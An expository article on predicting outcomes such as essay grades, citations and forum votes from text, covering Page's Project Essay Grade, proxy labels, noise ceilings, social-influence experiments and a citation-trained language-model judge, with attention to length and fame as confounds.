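# Predicting human outcomes from large text corpora, and the risk that models score length and formatting instead of quality

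## What it means to predict an outcome from text

Predicting an outcome from text is a task in statistics and machine learning in which a program uses a piece of writing to estimate something that later happened to that writing or to the person it describes. The outcome might be the grade a teacher gave an essay, the number of citations a research paper received, or the votes readers cast on a forum post. If the text is a record of somebody's life, the outcome might be whether that person changed jobs or had a child. Schools, journals, websites and public registers record such outcomes in very large numbers for their own purposes, so a developer can often obtain them without paying anyone to label the text.

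The recorded value of the outcome is the label. The developer gathers many texts with their labels and describes each text by its features, which are measurable properties such as the number of words. (Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, form their own features from the raw words.) The simplest model is a weighted sum:

predicted grade = w₀ + w₁ × (number of words) + w₂ × (number of commas) + …

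Training means finding the weights that bring the predictions closest to the labels. Ordinary regression does this by minimizing the sum of squared errors. A model with many features can fit chance patterns in its training data, so the developer holds back some texts as test data and measures accuracy on those.

Correlation and pairwise accuracy are two common measures of accuracy. Correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when predictions and labels lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picks the item with the better outcome, so random guessing scores 50%. If predictions and labels jointly follow a bell curve, pairwise accuracy equals ½ + arcsin(r)/π. A correlation of .50 then corresponds to a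 pairwise accuracy of about 67%, and a correlation of .71 to about 75%.

### Merit, grade and word count

Suppose a school wants to know which of its pupils' essays are good. The target quality is merit, meaning how well an essay argues and explains. The school has no record of merit, only the grades teachers gave. A grade is a proxy label because it reflects merit but also the teacher's taste and tiredness. A model trained on the grades may learn that long essays tend to get high ones, since pupils with more to say write more. Word count is then a proxy feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but isn't part of merit.

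A model that predicts grades from essays can fail because the grades are biased or because it relies on a feature such as length. If the teacher favors long essays, the grades are biased, and a model that reproduces them perfectly will have the same bias. If the teacher is fair and good essays at this school happen to be long, the grades are sound and the fault is in the model's reliance on length. Such a model will predict a higher grade when a pupil pads an essay with two hundred words of repetition, though the teacher would have marked the essay down. Ordinary test data will not reveal either problem, because the biased teacher's test grades have the same bias and hardly any of the fair teacher's test essays are padded.

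Some countable features are part of the quality a model is meant to score, not just proxies for it. Most teachers consider spelling mistakes part of poor writing, so a model that counts them directly measures a small part of writing quality.

Social scientists call the unobserved quality a construct, and machine learning practitioners call the label a target variable. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they turn constructs, such as the "authenticity" of student writing or a patient's "healthcare need", into target variables. A team might predict the cost of a patient's care because cost is on file and need is not. The data scientists wanted target variables to be both valid and predictable, and some replaced a candidate when it proved too hard to predict. This is understandable when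 data are limited, but it favours labels that are easy to predict, and a label can be easy to predict because it correlates with something as simple as length.

### Project Essay Grade

The best early example is Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Page coined the terms "trin" and "prox". A trin is a variable of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as the aptness of an essay's word choice. Computers of the time usually could not measure trins directly. A prox is a variable a computer can measure that approximates a trin or correlates with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words, which the program found by looking up each word in a list of common ones.

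Page had 272 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, and at least four teachers independently rated the overall quality of each one. His team chose thirty countable properties, called proxes, that they guessed might correlate with the ratings. Clerical workers typed the essays onto punched cards, a FORTRAN program on an IBM 7040 counted the proxes, and a standard regression program found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' ratings. Each weight is how far the predicted rating moves, in standard deviations, when that prox rises by one standard deviation and the other twenty-nine stay constant.

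| Prox | Correlation with the teachers' ratings | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length (standard deviation) | .53 | .30 |
| Average word length | .51 | .12 |
| Common words, from a standard list | −.48 | −.07 |
| Commas | .34 | .09 |
| Length of essay in words | .32 | .32 |
| Prepositions | .25 | .10 |
| Apostrophes | −.23 | −.06 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 | −.13 |
| Number of paragraphs | .06 | −.11 |
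| Average sentence length | .04 | −.13 |

The best weighted sum of all thirty counts, or proxes, had a correlation of .71 with the teachers' pooled rating, and a second set of essays by the same students gave .71 again. The proxes therefore accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings. Word count received the largest weight, although its own correlation with the ratings was .32, enough to account for a tenth of the variation. Word length correlated more strongly with the ratings, but the regression divided the weight among average word length, its variation and the number of common words, which overlap a good deal.

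The figure of .71 comes from the same essays that set the weights, so it overstates how well the program would do on new ones. Page also ran a stricter test, fitting the weights on 138 essays and applying them to 138 others by different students. He then printed the correlations among five judges, four teachers and the program, under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" He did not give the answer in the 1967 paper, but his later chapter *Project Essay Grade: PEG* indicates that the program was Judge C.

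Each row below covers one judge's correlations with the teachers (for a teacher, with the other three).

| Judge | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | .44 | .51 | .57 |
| Teacher B | .51 | .56 | .61 |
| Judge C, the program | .48 | .50 | .53 |
| Teacher D | .44 | .53 | .59 |
| Teacher E | .57 | .59 | .61 |

The correlations between the program, Judge C, and the four teachers average .50, while the teachers' correlations with one another average .55. The least typical teacher, Judge A, averages .51 with the other three. The program was therefore at the lower edge of the human range, close enough for Page to call the five judges indistinguishable for practical purposes. Page's full set of correlations implies that the program correlated about .62 with the average of the four teachers. Comparing this with .71 gives an idea of how much accuracy a model loses on essays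 it was not fitted to.

Critics had told Page that a machine might be able to grade mechanics but not originality. In 1966 he had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight teachers rating each essay, and used the same thirty proxes to predict each trait. After corrections for chance fit and for the unreliability of the teachers' ratings, the predictions correlated with the ratings at .78 for creativity and .69 for mechanics. Page took this as an answer to the critics. The result is still strange, because comma counts and word lengths don't look like measures of creativity. Page's later chapter contains a likely explanation, which is that judges' ratings of different traits are closely correlated because many judges in effect give their overall opinion several times. If so, the program was predicting that same overall opinion for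 all five traits.

### What the result established

Page showed that a program can use counts of surface features to simulate teachers' grades about as well as one teacher's grades match another's, on essays like those it was trained on. The result surprised people, and later versions of the program improved on it.

Page had not shown that the thirty counts measure the quality of writing. He distinguished simulating the human judgment, "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced", from a true analysis of the essay, and he placed his early work under simulation. He also acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order. Shuffling the words inside every sentence of a good essay would leave the score and nearly all the counts unchanged.

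However, he used the term "trin" inconsistently. A trin was supposed to be a quality such as aptness of word choice, but in the procedure the teachers' ratings "formed the trins", so the ratings replaced the quality they were meant to measure. The later chapter turns this into a principle that human judges must define an essay's true quality, and that averaging over more judges brings the rating closer to it. This definition of merit is defensible. It removes most of the gap between merit and a well-averaged grade, but does not change the gap between the grade and the word count.

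The project drew objections from its first year, including a critique by Davis (1965), in *Look Upon Ayodha*, that the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, has on file. Haswell, in *Automatons and Automated Scoring*, reports that writing teachers dismissed the work as misguided and trivial. The more useful criticisms gave examples of essays the program would score wrongly. Rudner and Gagne (2001), in *An Overview of Three Approaches to Scoring Written Essays by Computer*, pointed out that a well-written essay about baking a cake could score highly as an answer on the causes of the American Civil War. Viadero (1995), in *Magic Marker*, had already reported a student's account of getting a high score from a revised version of the program with a grammatical essay arguing that an outdoor recreation club would expose children to rabid aardvarks, sharks in the swimming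 pools and tsunamis.

In the later chapter, Page answered such critics by asking how anyone knows that a human judge is qualified. Testing programmes drop judges whose scores correlate poorly with everyone else's, he argued, and the computer would meet that standard. The argument has some force, because it is inconsistent to accept agreement as proof of competence in a person and reject it in a program. But agreement between two teachers is informative largely because both have read the essay, and two readers are unlikely to give the same grades unless they respond to what it says. The program bases its grades on features such as word length and essay length, so it will agree with teachers only as long as better essays tend to be longer and use longer words. Page acknowledged that his trials on a teacher-licensing examination used only "good-faith" essays by motivated candidates. Chung and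 Baker, in the same book, call agreement with human scores a necessary but insufficient condition for validity, and observe that developers rarely test a scoring system in the setting where people will use it.

### From the label to the quality behind it

Even if the score correlates positively with the grade, and the grade with merit, the score may not correlate positively with merit. Significance's *Correlation and causation explained* gives an example from the New York Yankees' regulars in the 2000 baseball season. Players with more triples tended to have more base hits (r = .53), and players with more base hits tended to have more home runs (.29), but triples and home runs had a slightly negative correlation (−.10). One unusual player was enough to make that last correlation negative, which shows how little the other two constrained it.

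The exact limits are known, and *When is correlation transitive* gives a short proof. If the score correlates a with the grade, and the grade correlates b with merit, then the correlation between score and merit lies somewhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Page's model scores correlate .71 with grades. If grades correlate .70 with merit, which is a guess and perhaps a generous one, the correlation between scores and merit could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 1. A model that predicts grades this well could therefore be an almost perfect measure of merit or no measure of it at all. With nothing else known, a reasonable expectation is the middle of that range, about .50, which is the product of the two correlations. The true figure depends on the part of the score that the grade does not explain. It is above .50 if essays that score higher than their grades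 warrant also tend to be better than their grades suggest, and below .50 if those essays tend to be padded.

Better prediction brings these limits closer together. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), on proxy labels in decision-making, describes an oracle that predicts the proxy without error. When a = 1, both limits in the formula equal b, so the oracle measures merit exactly as well as the grade does, but its accuracy doesn't reveal the value of b. The paper recommends checking a model trained on one label against other outcomes that experts expect to reflect the same quality. For essays, those might be grades from another school or marks in later courses.

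*Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for research with such models, distinguishes forecasting an outcome from measuring a concept. An examination board that only wants to know what grade a teacher would give can judge the model by its accuracy on new essays, provided their grades were not in its training data. If the board wants to know how well its candidates write, it also needs a separate sample of carefully assessed essays to show where the model's scores are wrong. And it needs to know that the scores vary with the quality of the writing and not with what *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) calls "superficial regularities such as topic, style, or length".

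Citations, votes and every other label that people use as a stand-in for quality raise the same question of when an accurate prediction of the label is also evidence about quality.

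## Choosing the outcome: what citations, votes and ratings record

People cite papers, vote for posts and give essays high grades for many reasons besides quality. A developer who wants to use citations, votes or grades as labels needs to know what else affects them.

| Label | Quality it usually stands for | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Scientific merit | Size and habits of the field, years since publication, fame of the authors and the journal, fashion for a topic |
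| Forum votes | Worth to readers | Number of readers that day, position on the page, earlier votes, agreement with the conclusion |
| Star ratings | Quality of a book or product | Who bothers to rate, earlier ratings, price and expectations |
| Grades | Merit of the work | The teacher's severity and taste, handwriting, the standard of the class |
| Diagnoses | Illness | Access to a doctor, local medical habits, the patient's willingness to report symptoms |

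Some of these influences are easy to reduce. Bibliometricians divide each paper's citation count by the average for its field and year, so a paper with 20 citations scores 2 where the average is 10 and 0.5 where it is 40. Fame and fashion are harder to adjust for because nobody counts them.

Forum votes depend heavily on the size of the audience. On Reddit, a site where users submit links and vote on them, a popular post can attract thousands of comments, but Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, note that the site shows only the top 200 by default. Few people vote on the rest. In the third quarter of 2019, staff at the discussion forum LessWrong tried to increase the site's total karma, its name for vote scores. Their team update, *Why we spent Q3 optimizing for karma*, reports a 39% rise over the previous quarter on a weighted measure, with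 weekly peaks around special events and controversial posts. One change was to stop logging people out after 90 days, and the number of logged-in users then rose from 600 a week to over 800. Only logged-in users can vote, so the same post would probably have collected more karma in October than in June. A commenter objected that without a control group nobody could tell what effect each change had. Whichever changes were responsible, the total moved a lot for reasons unrelated to any one post, which is a problem for anyone using karma as a label.

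It is also unclear what a vote means. A reader may vote for a post because the argument is sound, she agrees with the conclusion, she wants to thank the author, or the post supports her side in a quarrel. The score adds all these votes together. LessWrong has tried a separate vote for agreement, which helps, but most sites record a single number.

### Chance and social influence

Two posts of equal quality with equal audiences can get very different scores because people can see how others have voted. This effect is hard to measure from ordinary records because each post has only one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, avoided this problem by giving the same songs several histories.

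The experimenters built a website, Music Lab, with 48 songs by essentially unknown bands. A total of 14,341 visitors, most of them from an American website for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download them. One visitor in five, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experimenters assigned the others at random to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. The experiment ran twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and about 1,400 in the independent group. In the first run, every visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded.

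The experimenters measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in a world, and its quality by its share in the independent group, whose members could not see anyone else's choices. They measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between every two worlds. Even groups that choose independently will differ somewhat by chance, so they compared this figure with the difference between random halves of the independent group, each about the size of one world. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did in both runs, and the gap between the most and least popular songs was also wider in the worlds. Both effects were larger in the second run. Better songs did better on average, and the best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

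The comparison between the worlds and the independent group is convincing because visitors were assigned at random. The comparison between the two runs is weaker because the share of female visitors rose from 36% in the first run to 74% in the second, and the page layout changed along with the order of the songs. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics. They conclude that experts fail to pick hits because success is partly unpredictable, no matter how well someone knows the songs.

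A single early up-vote can raise a comment's final score. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, ran a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave some new comments an up-vote, gave others a down-vote and left the rest alone. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that random assignment was necessary because a comment with high early ratings may simply be good, in which case its high later ratings are not evidence of influence. The extra up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. The extra down-vote attracted more down-votes, but these were cancelled out by up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting it. According to MIT News, the up-vote had an effect on stories about politics, business, and culture and society,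 but not on stories about economics, IT or general news.

Glenski and Weninger found a different pattern when they cast random votes on Reddit in 2013 and 2014. Across 93,019 posts, one up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average and one down-vote lowered it by 5%. In a separate experiment on comments, the up-vote had no clear effect, while the down-vote cut the final score by 37%. Users did not correct the unfair down-votes. A few posts have very high scores, which makes averages unstable, but the effects on posts were still significant without the top 1%.

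The effect of an early vote therefore varies by site, by topic, and between posts and comments, so a developer cannot remove it by subtracting a fixed amount. A single stray vote does not make scores useless, because an 11% or 25% change is small compared with the difference between an ignored post and a popular one. But in ordinary use every vote can influence the next, and Music Lab gives a better idea of the total effect.

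### The noise ceiling

If part of an outcome is luck, there is a limit to how well any model can predict it from the text. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Suppose a publisher could release the same 1,000 stories twice, to two similar audiences that had no contact with each other, and count the votes each time:

votes in release 1 = T + E₁

votes in release 2 = T + E₂

Here T is the number of votes a story would get on average over many releases, and E₁ and E₂ are the luck of each release. Assume that luck varies equally in both releases and is unrelated to T and to the luck in the other one. The correlation between the two releases is then the share of the variation in votes that comes from T:

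correlation between releases = Var(T) / Var(T + E)

Say this correlation is .5, so that half the variation is luck. The best possible model would predict T exactly, and its correlation with the votes in one release would be

Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(T + E)) = √(Var(T) / Var(T + E)) = √.5 ≈ .71.

No prediction from the text can be expected to do better than a perfect prediction of T, because the text is the same in both releases and contains no information about the luck in either. This ceiling is higher than .5 because the votes in one release are partly luck, which makes them a less accurate guide to the votes in the other than a perfect prediction of T would be.

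The last column uses the bell-curve formula for pairwise accuracy.

| Correlation between two releases | Highest expected correlation for a model | Highest expected pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| .25 | .50 | 67% |
| .50 | .71 | 75% |
| .72 | .85 | 82% |
| .90 | .95 | 90% |

A model that picks the more popular of two stories 70% of the time may be poor or nearly as good as possible, depending on the ceiling. A model that is also given the first hour's votes can exceed the ceiling, because those votes already contain some of the luck. If a model that is supposed to use only the text clearly exceeds the ceiling, information about the outcome probably got into its input. The practical limit can also be lower than the table suggests. If a famous author's name appears on both releases, her fame is part of T, but a model given only the story cannot use it.

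Publishers do not usually release the same work twice, so developers estimate the ceiling from repeated, independent judgments of the same item. Splitting the voters on a Reddit post into random halves and correlating the two half-scores across posts would overestimate the ceiling. The halves would agree partly because both saw the same running total and followed the same early votes, like two halves of one Music Lab world.

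In his essay-grading study, Page had independent judgments from eight teachers per essay. From the agreement among them he calculated the reliability of their pooled rating, which is the correlation to expect between the pooled ratings of two such groups of eight. It was .72 for creativity and .85 for mechanics. His program's predictions correlated .66 with the pooled creativity rating, after an allowance for chance fit. Dividing by the ceiling gives the correlation to expect if the teachers' ratings contained no random error:

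.66 / √.72 = .78

For mechanics, the same calculation turns .64 into .69. The program had seemed about equally good at scoring both traits, but the correction made it appear much better at creativity, because the teachers had agreed less about creativity. Page concluded that the difficulty with creativity lay in the human ratings, not the program.

The corrected figure estimates how well the program would agree with the average rating from an unlimited number of such teachers, which nobody can observe. The correction removes only errors that differ from teacher to teacher. If all eight teachers were impressed by long words, their shared taste would count as part of the true rating, and the program would get credit for matching it.

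Page's figures also show how noisy a single rating is. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, gives the reliability of an average of n independent ratings when any two of them correlate r:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A reliability of .72 for eight teachers implies that two individual teachers' creativity ratings correlated at only about .24. The ceiling for predicting one teacher's rating would be √.24, or about .49. A model with a correlation below .49 might already be close to the best possible, and a developer who didn't know the ceiling could waste a lot of time trying to improve it.

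### Repeatable labels that measure the wrong thing

A label can be highly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients get extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients who got the same risk score from one widely used algorithm. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients, so even accurate cost predictions understated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

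The researchers found this problem by comparing the scores with a second measure, signs of uncontrolled illness. The usual test of accuracy would have missed it because that test compares predicted costs with actual costs. More data would not have solved the problem. Random errors in costs cancel out over many patients, but these errors all went in the same direction for one group.

Mental health research has a similar difficulty. Clinical records are private, so many researchers train models on social media users who have publicly announced a diagnosis, and use the announcement as the label. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) studied three common substitutes for a clinical diagnosis. Models trained on them did well on held-out data of the same kind but poorly on actual patients, partly because the people in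 the training data were not typical of patients. People who announce a diagnosis to strangers probably also write about the illness more than most patients do, and a model can score well by detecting this. Some of them may also not have the condition they claim.

### Outcomes that exist only for some

Universities have marks only for students they admitted, funding agencies have results only for projects they funded, and journals have citations only for papers they published. Statisticians call these selective labels. A model trained on them has no direct evidence about rejected people or papers, which are often the ones a user wants it to judge.

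Selection also makes useful predictors look weak. Suppose a score correlates .50 with later marks among all applicants and the university admits the top half by that score. If scores and marks follow a bell curve, the correlation among the admitted students is only about .33. If the university admits only the top tenth, the correlation is about .23. The score is still just as informative about applicants, but the admitted students have similar scores, so differences in their marks mostly come from other things.

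Selection can also create false patterns when admission depends on several things. Students admitted with weak essays usually got in because of strong exam results, so a model trained on admitted students' marks may predict equal or even higher marks for students with weak essays.

*Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports something like the first effect. It used data from H1 Connect, a service on which biomedical researchers recommend papers. The best model, which saw only titles and abstracts, was 84% accurate at separating papers with at least three recommendations from papers in the same journal issue with none. In a second test, which used only papers with a single recommendation, the models predicted the recommending expert's rating on a three-level scale. The best accuracy was 46%, compared with 33% for guessing. The models'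 correlations with citations were also notably lower among the recommended papers.

Selection only partly explains this. The first test left out papers with one or two recommendations, which made it easier, and the second relied on a single expert's opinion, which is noisy enough to limit how high the correlation could be. The two tests also used different correlation statistics. Wu and colleagues counted every paper with no recommendation as low quality, but a good paper may have had none because no expert on the service read it.

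The most reliable remedy is to collect some of the missing outcomes. For example, a funding agency could fund a few borderline applications by lottery, or follow the careers of people it rejected. Without such data, the model's accuracy on accepted applications is weak evidence of its accuracy on rejected ones.

### The case for noisy labels

People who train models on votes and citations know that these labels are noisy, but argue that a very large number of noisy judgments can contain more information than a few careful ones. The Spearman–Brown formula supports this argument. If any two readers' opinions of a post correlate at .10 and any two experts' opinions correlate at .40, the average of 100 independent readers has a reliability of .92, compared with .67 for the average of three experts. Most developers can get 100 readers more easily than three experts.

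Having many labels also helps in training, because random errors tend to cancel out over many texts. A model trained on 100,000 noisy labels may therefore learn better weights than one trained on 500 careful ones, as long as the errors are unrelated to the features. If readers give extra votes to long posts regardless of merit, the model will learn to score long posts higher.

There is also evidence that popular feedback contains information about quality. In an experiment on large public Facebook pages, *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (2017) compared ordering comments by date with ordering them by feedback from other users. When the order depended on feedback, people saw better comments and wrote better ones in response. In Music Lab, too, better songs did better on average, even where visitors could see one another's choices.

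Still, averaging more readers only removes their individual disagreements and leaves their shared opinion, so the value of the average depends on how closely that opinion follows the target quality. Suppose the experts' shared opinion correlates .90 with merit. The average of three experts then correlates .90 × √.67, or about .73, with merit. The average of 100 readers does better only if their shared opinion correlates more than about .77 with merit. If it correlates .60, their average correlates .57, and adding more readers cannot raise that above .60. This calculation also assumes that readers vote independently, but on most sites they can see the score before they vote.

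Votes are a good label for some purposes and a bad one for others. Readers of a cooking site are probably excellent judges of whether a recipe works, but they would be much worse at judging whether a medical claim is true, because few of them could check it.

### Questions to ask of a label

- What could give a bad item a high value? If the answer is a large audience or an early date, the developer can compare items with similar audiences and dates.
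- Could the people who produced the label see one another's judgments? If so, their agreement is not a safe estimate of the noise ceiling.
- How well would a second, independent label agree with the first? Even a few hundred items with two labels each give a rough ceiling.
- Is the label systematically too low or too high for some group of people or some kind of text? Answering this takes a second measure of the target quality, as in the health care case.
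- Who or what has no label, and will the model have to judge them?
- Do careful experts agree with the label on a small random sample? If they don't, a larger training set will not help.

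## Building labelled data from votes and citations

The usual way to turn votes and citations into labels is to compare each item only with others that had a similar chance of attracting them:

1. Collect the items, each with its text, community or field, date and count. Include items that got no votes or citations, because a collection of popular posts can't show a model what unpopular ones look like.
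2. Wait until the counts have settled, which usually takes days for forum posts and years for papers.
3. Group items from the same community and the same period.
4. Within each group, form pairs in which one item has clearly more votes or citations, and label that item the winner.
5. Remove duplicates, such as reposts and revised versions, and keep every item in a test pair out of the training pairs. Otherwise the model may simply remember how an item did.
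6. Train the model to pick the winner, listing the winner first in half the pairs and second in the other half.

### Why pairs are used instead of raw counts

Suppose a forum has a large cooking community and a small beekeeping one.

| Post | Community | Month | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cooking | March | 420 |
| B | Cooking | March | 150 |
| C | Cooking | March | 138 |
| D | Beekeeping | March | 31 |
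| E | Beekeeping | March | 9 |
| F | Beekeeping | June | 12 |

A model trained on the raw vote counts would learn to associate cooking words with high scores, because the least popular cooking post has over four times the votes of the most popular beekeeping post. To prevent this, the developer keeps a pair only if both posts come from the same community and month, and the winner has at least ten more votes than the loser and at least twice as many. Six posts make fifteen possible pairs, of which three pass. The table shows those three and some of the rejected pairs.

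| Pair | Votes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 420, 150 | Keep, A wins |
| A and C | 420, 138 | Keep, A wins |
| D and E | 31, 9 | Keep, D wins |
| B and C | 150, 138 | Reject, too close |
| D and F | 31, 12 | Reject, different months |
| C and D | 138, 31 | Reject, different communities |

The reasoning behind this is easiest to see with logarithms. Suppose that

log(votes) = g + q + e,

where g is the effect of the community and month, q is the appeal of the post and e is luck. Two posts from the same community and month have the same g, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other:

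log(votes for A) − log(votes for B) = (q of A − q of B) + (e of A − e of B).

Many models trained on pairs give each text a score s and turn the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s of A − s of B)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718…

A post that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Adding ten points to every cooking post would change none of these probabilities, so training does not reward the model for scoring cooking posts above beekeeping posts. Its scores therefore don't show whether a cooking post is better than a beekeeping post.

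Converting vote or citation counts into pairs loses information. Each pair records which post had the higher count but not by how much, and a post without a suitable partner is dropped. The pairs also aren't independent evidence. If a post's count was high partly by luck, every pair it wins partly reflects that luck. A developer who makes a million pairs from a hundred thousand posts still has only a hundred thousand counts.

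Some researchers keep the numbers for these reasons. *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) trained a model to predict ln(1 + C), where C is the number of citations a paper receives in a fixed number of years after publication. The fixed period gives old and new papers equal time to collect citations, and the logarithm keeps a few highly cited papers from dominating the training. The inputs were the title, abstract and publication date. For papers from 2021, the predicted and actual five-year counts had a rank correlation of .62. Li and Jacobson did not divide the counts by the field average because their field labels were too coarse. Some of the correlation may therefore come from recognising which fields cite a lot, an ability that would not help with pairs of papers matched by field.

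### How large the difference should be

A small difference in votes may be pure luck, so most developers set a minimum gap. The table shows the effect of that minimum if log votes follow a bell curve and half their variation is luck. Gaps are measured in standard deviations of log votes. The last column is for a model whose predictions correlate .50 with log votes.

| Gap between the two posts | Chance that the winner really has more appeal | Chance that the model picks the winner |
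|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 54% |
| 1 | 76% | 66% |
| 2 | 92% | 79% |

Requiring a wide gap in votes or citations between paired texts gives cleaner labels but fewer pairs. It also raises a model's accuracy, since the same model is right on 54% of close pairs and 79% of wide ones. Pairwise accuracies from two studies are therefore comparable only if their gaps are similar.

### A judge trained on citations

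Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) published the largest example of this method in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They started with 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to the end of 2024, and paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date. In each pair, one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the difference was at least 30% of the more cited paper's total. A pair with 20 and 12 citations would qualify. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% in physics and about 10% in computer science.

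They used these pairs to train several existing language models to name the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and publication dates. The most accurate of the resulting judges has 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers. For each pair, the model writes eight answers, each with reasoning and a choice, and a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The program subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each reward and divides the result by their standard deviation. If six answers are correct, each correct answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, and the program adjusts the model to make the correct answers more likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair.

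The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data but came from the same years. Its minimum gap was wider, at 32 citations and 50% of the winner's total. Every test pair therefore contains a paper with at least 32 citations, so the test doesn't measure how well the judge compares two rarely cited papers.

Because language models often favour whichever text comes first, each model compared every pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and got credit only if it named the more cited paper both times. One four-billion-parameter judge, for example, correctly named an overview of YOLOv11, a program that detects objects in images, as more cited than a paper on a specialised benchmark, but got no credit because it chose the benchmark paper when the order changed. Under this rule, random guessing scores 25%, not 50%, and a model that always picks the first paper scores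 zero. That is why some models scored far below 50% before training, including one with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 5.3%. After training it scored 61.9%, but much of that gain may come from greater consistency rather than better judgment.

The 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6%. The 13-point gain from training is far too large to be chance in a test of this size, but the judge's 11-pair lead over GPT-5.4 could be. The percentages by field imply that the judge got 23 more pairs right than GPT-5.4 in mathematics and physics and 12 fewer in the other fields, so only one of them was right on at least 35 pairs. If two equally good models differed on exactly 35 pairs, one would lead by 11 or more about 9% of the time. With 150 such pairs, which is more realistic, this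 would happen about 40% of the time.

Tong and colleagues also report that a majority vote of three general-purpose models was right on 84.4% of pairs, though those models may have judged each pair in only one order. The evidence supports the claim that training on citations brought a fairly small model level with much stronger ones, but not that the small model is better.

### Tests on newer papers and other outcomes

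The models may remember how older papers did, which is a problem for the main test. In one pair from 2018, the judge's written reasoning includes a citation total for the winner. Tong and colleagues therefore ran a test on papers from 2025, and repeated it on those published after the release of the model they had started from. Further tests used measures other than citations, or used biology papers. All figures in the table are for the 30-billion-parameter judge.

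| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Review scores at a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The results for late 2025 are the most convincing because the starting model was trained before those papers existed and could not have memorised them. However, the citation counts date from July 2026, when the newest papers were only about seven months old, so the test measures early attention more than lasting influence.

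The review scores come from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. To build the pairs, the researchers discarded papers whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers by average rating. The median difference within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In one pair, a theoretical paper rated 10 was paired with a paper on an Amharic word list rated 0. The judge's 88.5% accuracy on such pairs shows that it can usually tell the best submissions from the worst, but most conference decisions are about papers in between.

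The online attention score counts mentions in news, social media and similar sources, so it is closer to a second measure of popularity than to a measure of merit. In biology, the gain was nine pairs out of 160, which could be due to chance.

Another experiment trained the 30-billion-parameter model on computer science papers alone. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics, so at least some of what it learned applies across fields.

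### What the controls leave out

The judge does not receive authors' names, but it could do well by recognising famous laboratories or fashionable topics from the abstract. To check this, Tong and colleagues built two more test sets. The first has 541 pairs, each with two papers linked to the same computer science professor and from the same subfield and quarter of the year. For the second, they used a language model's numerical summaries of the texts to find 245 pairs with similar topics. Training improved accuracy on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 points depending on the set and model size.

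Recognising professors or broad topics can't fully explain these gains, but the judge may still use fame. When asked to compare Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models with a paper on a tool for extracting information, the judge correctly chose the Gemini report and gave its "brand power" as one reason. A model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of how it reached its answer, but this reason is plausible. Fame brings citations, so a model trained to predict citations should use it.

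The researchers did not control for the length or style of the abstracts, either in the training pairs or in any of the tests, and they report no length-only baseline. Swapping the order of two papers doesn't control for length, because both abstracts stay the same length. Matching on author and topic doesn't help much either, since one professor's abstracts can vary widely in length. The judge's choices may depend little on length, but the published tests can't establish that. Counting the words in 1,000 pairs of abstracts would take a few minutes and show how often the longer one wins.

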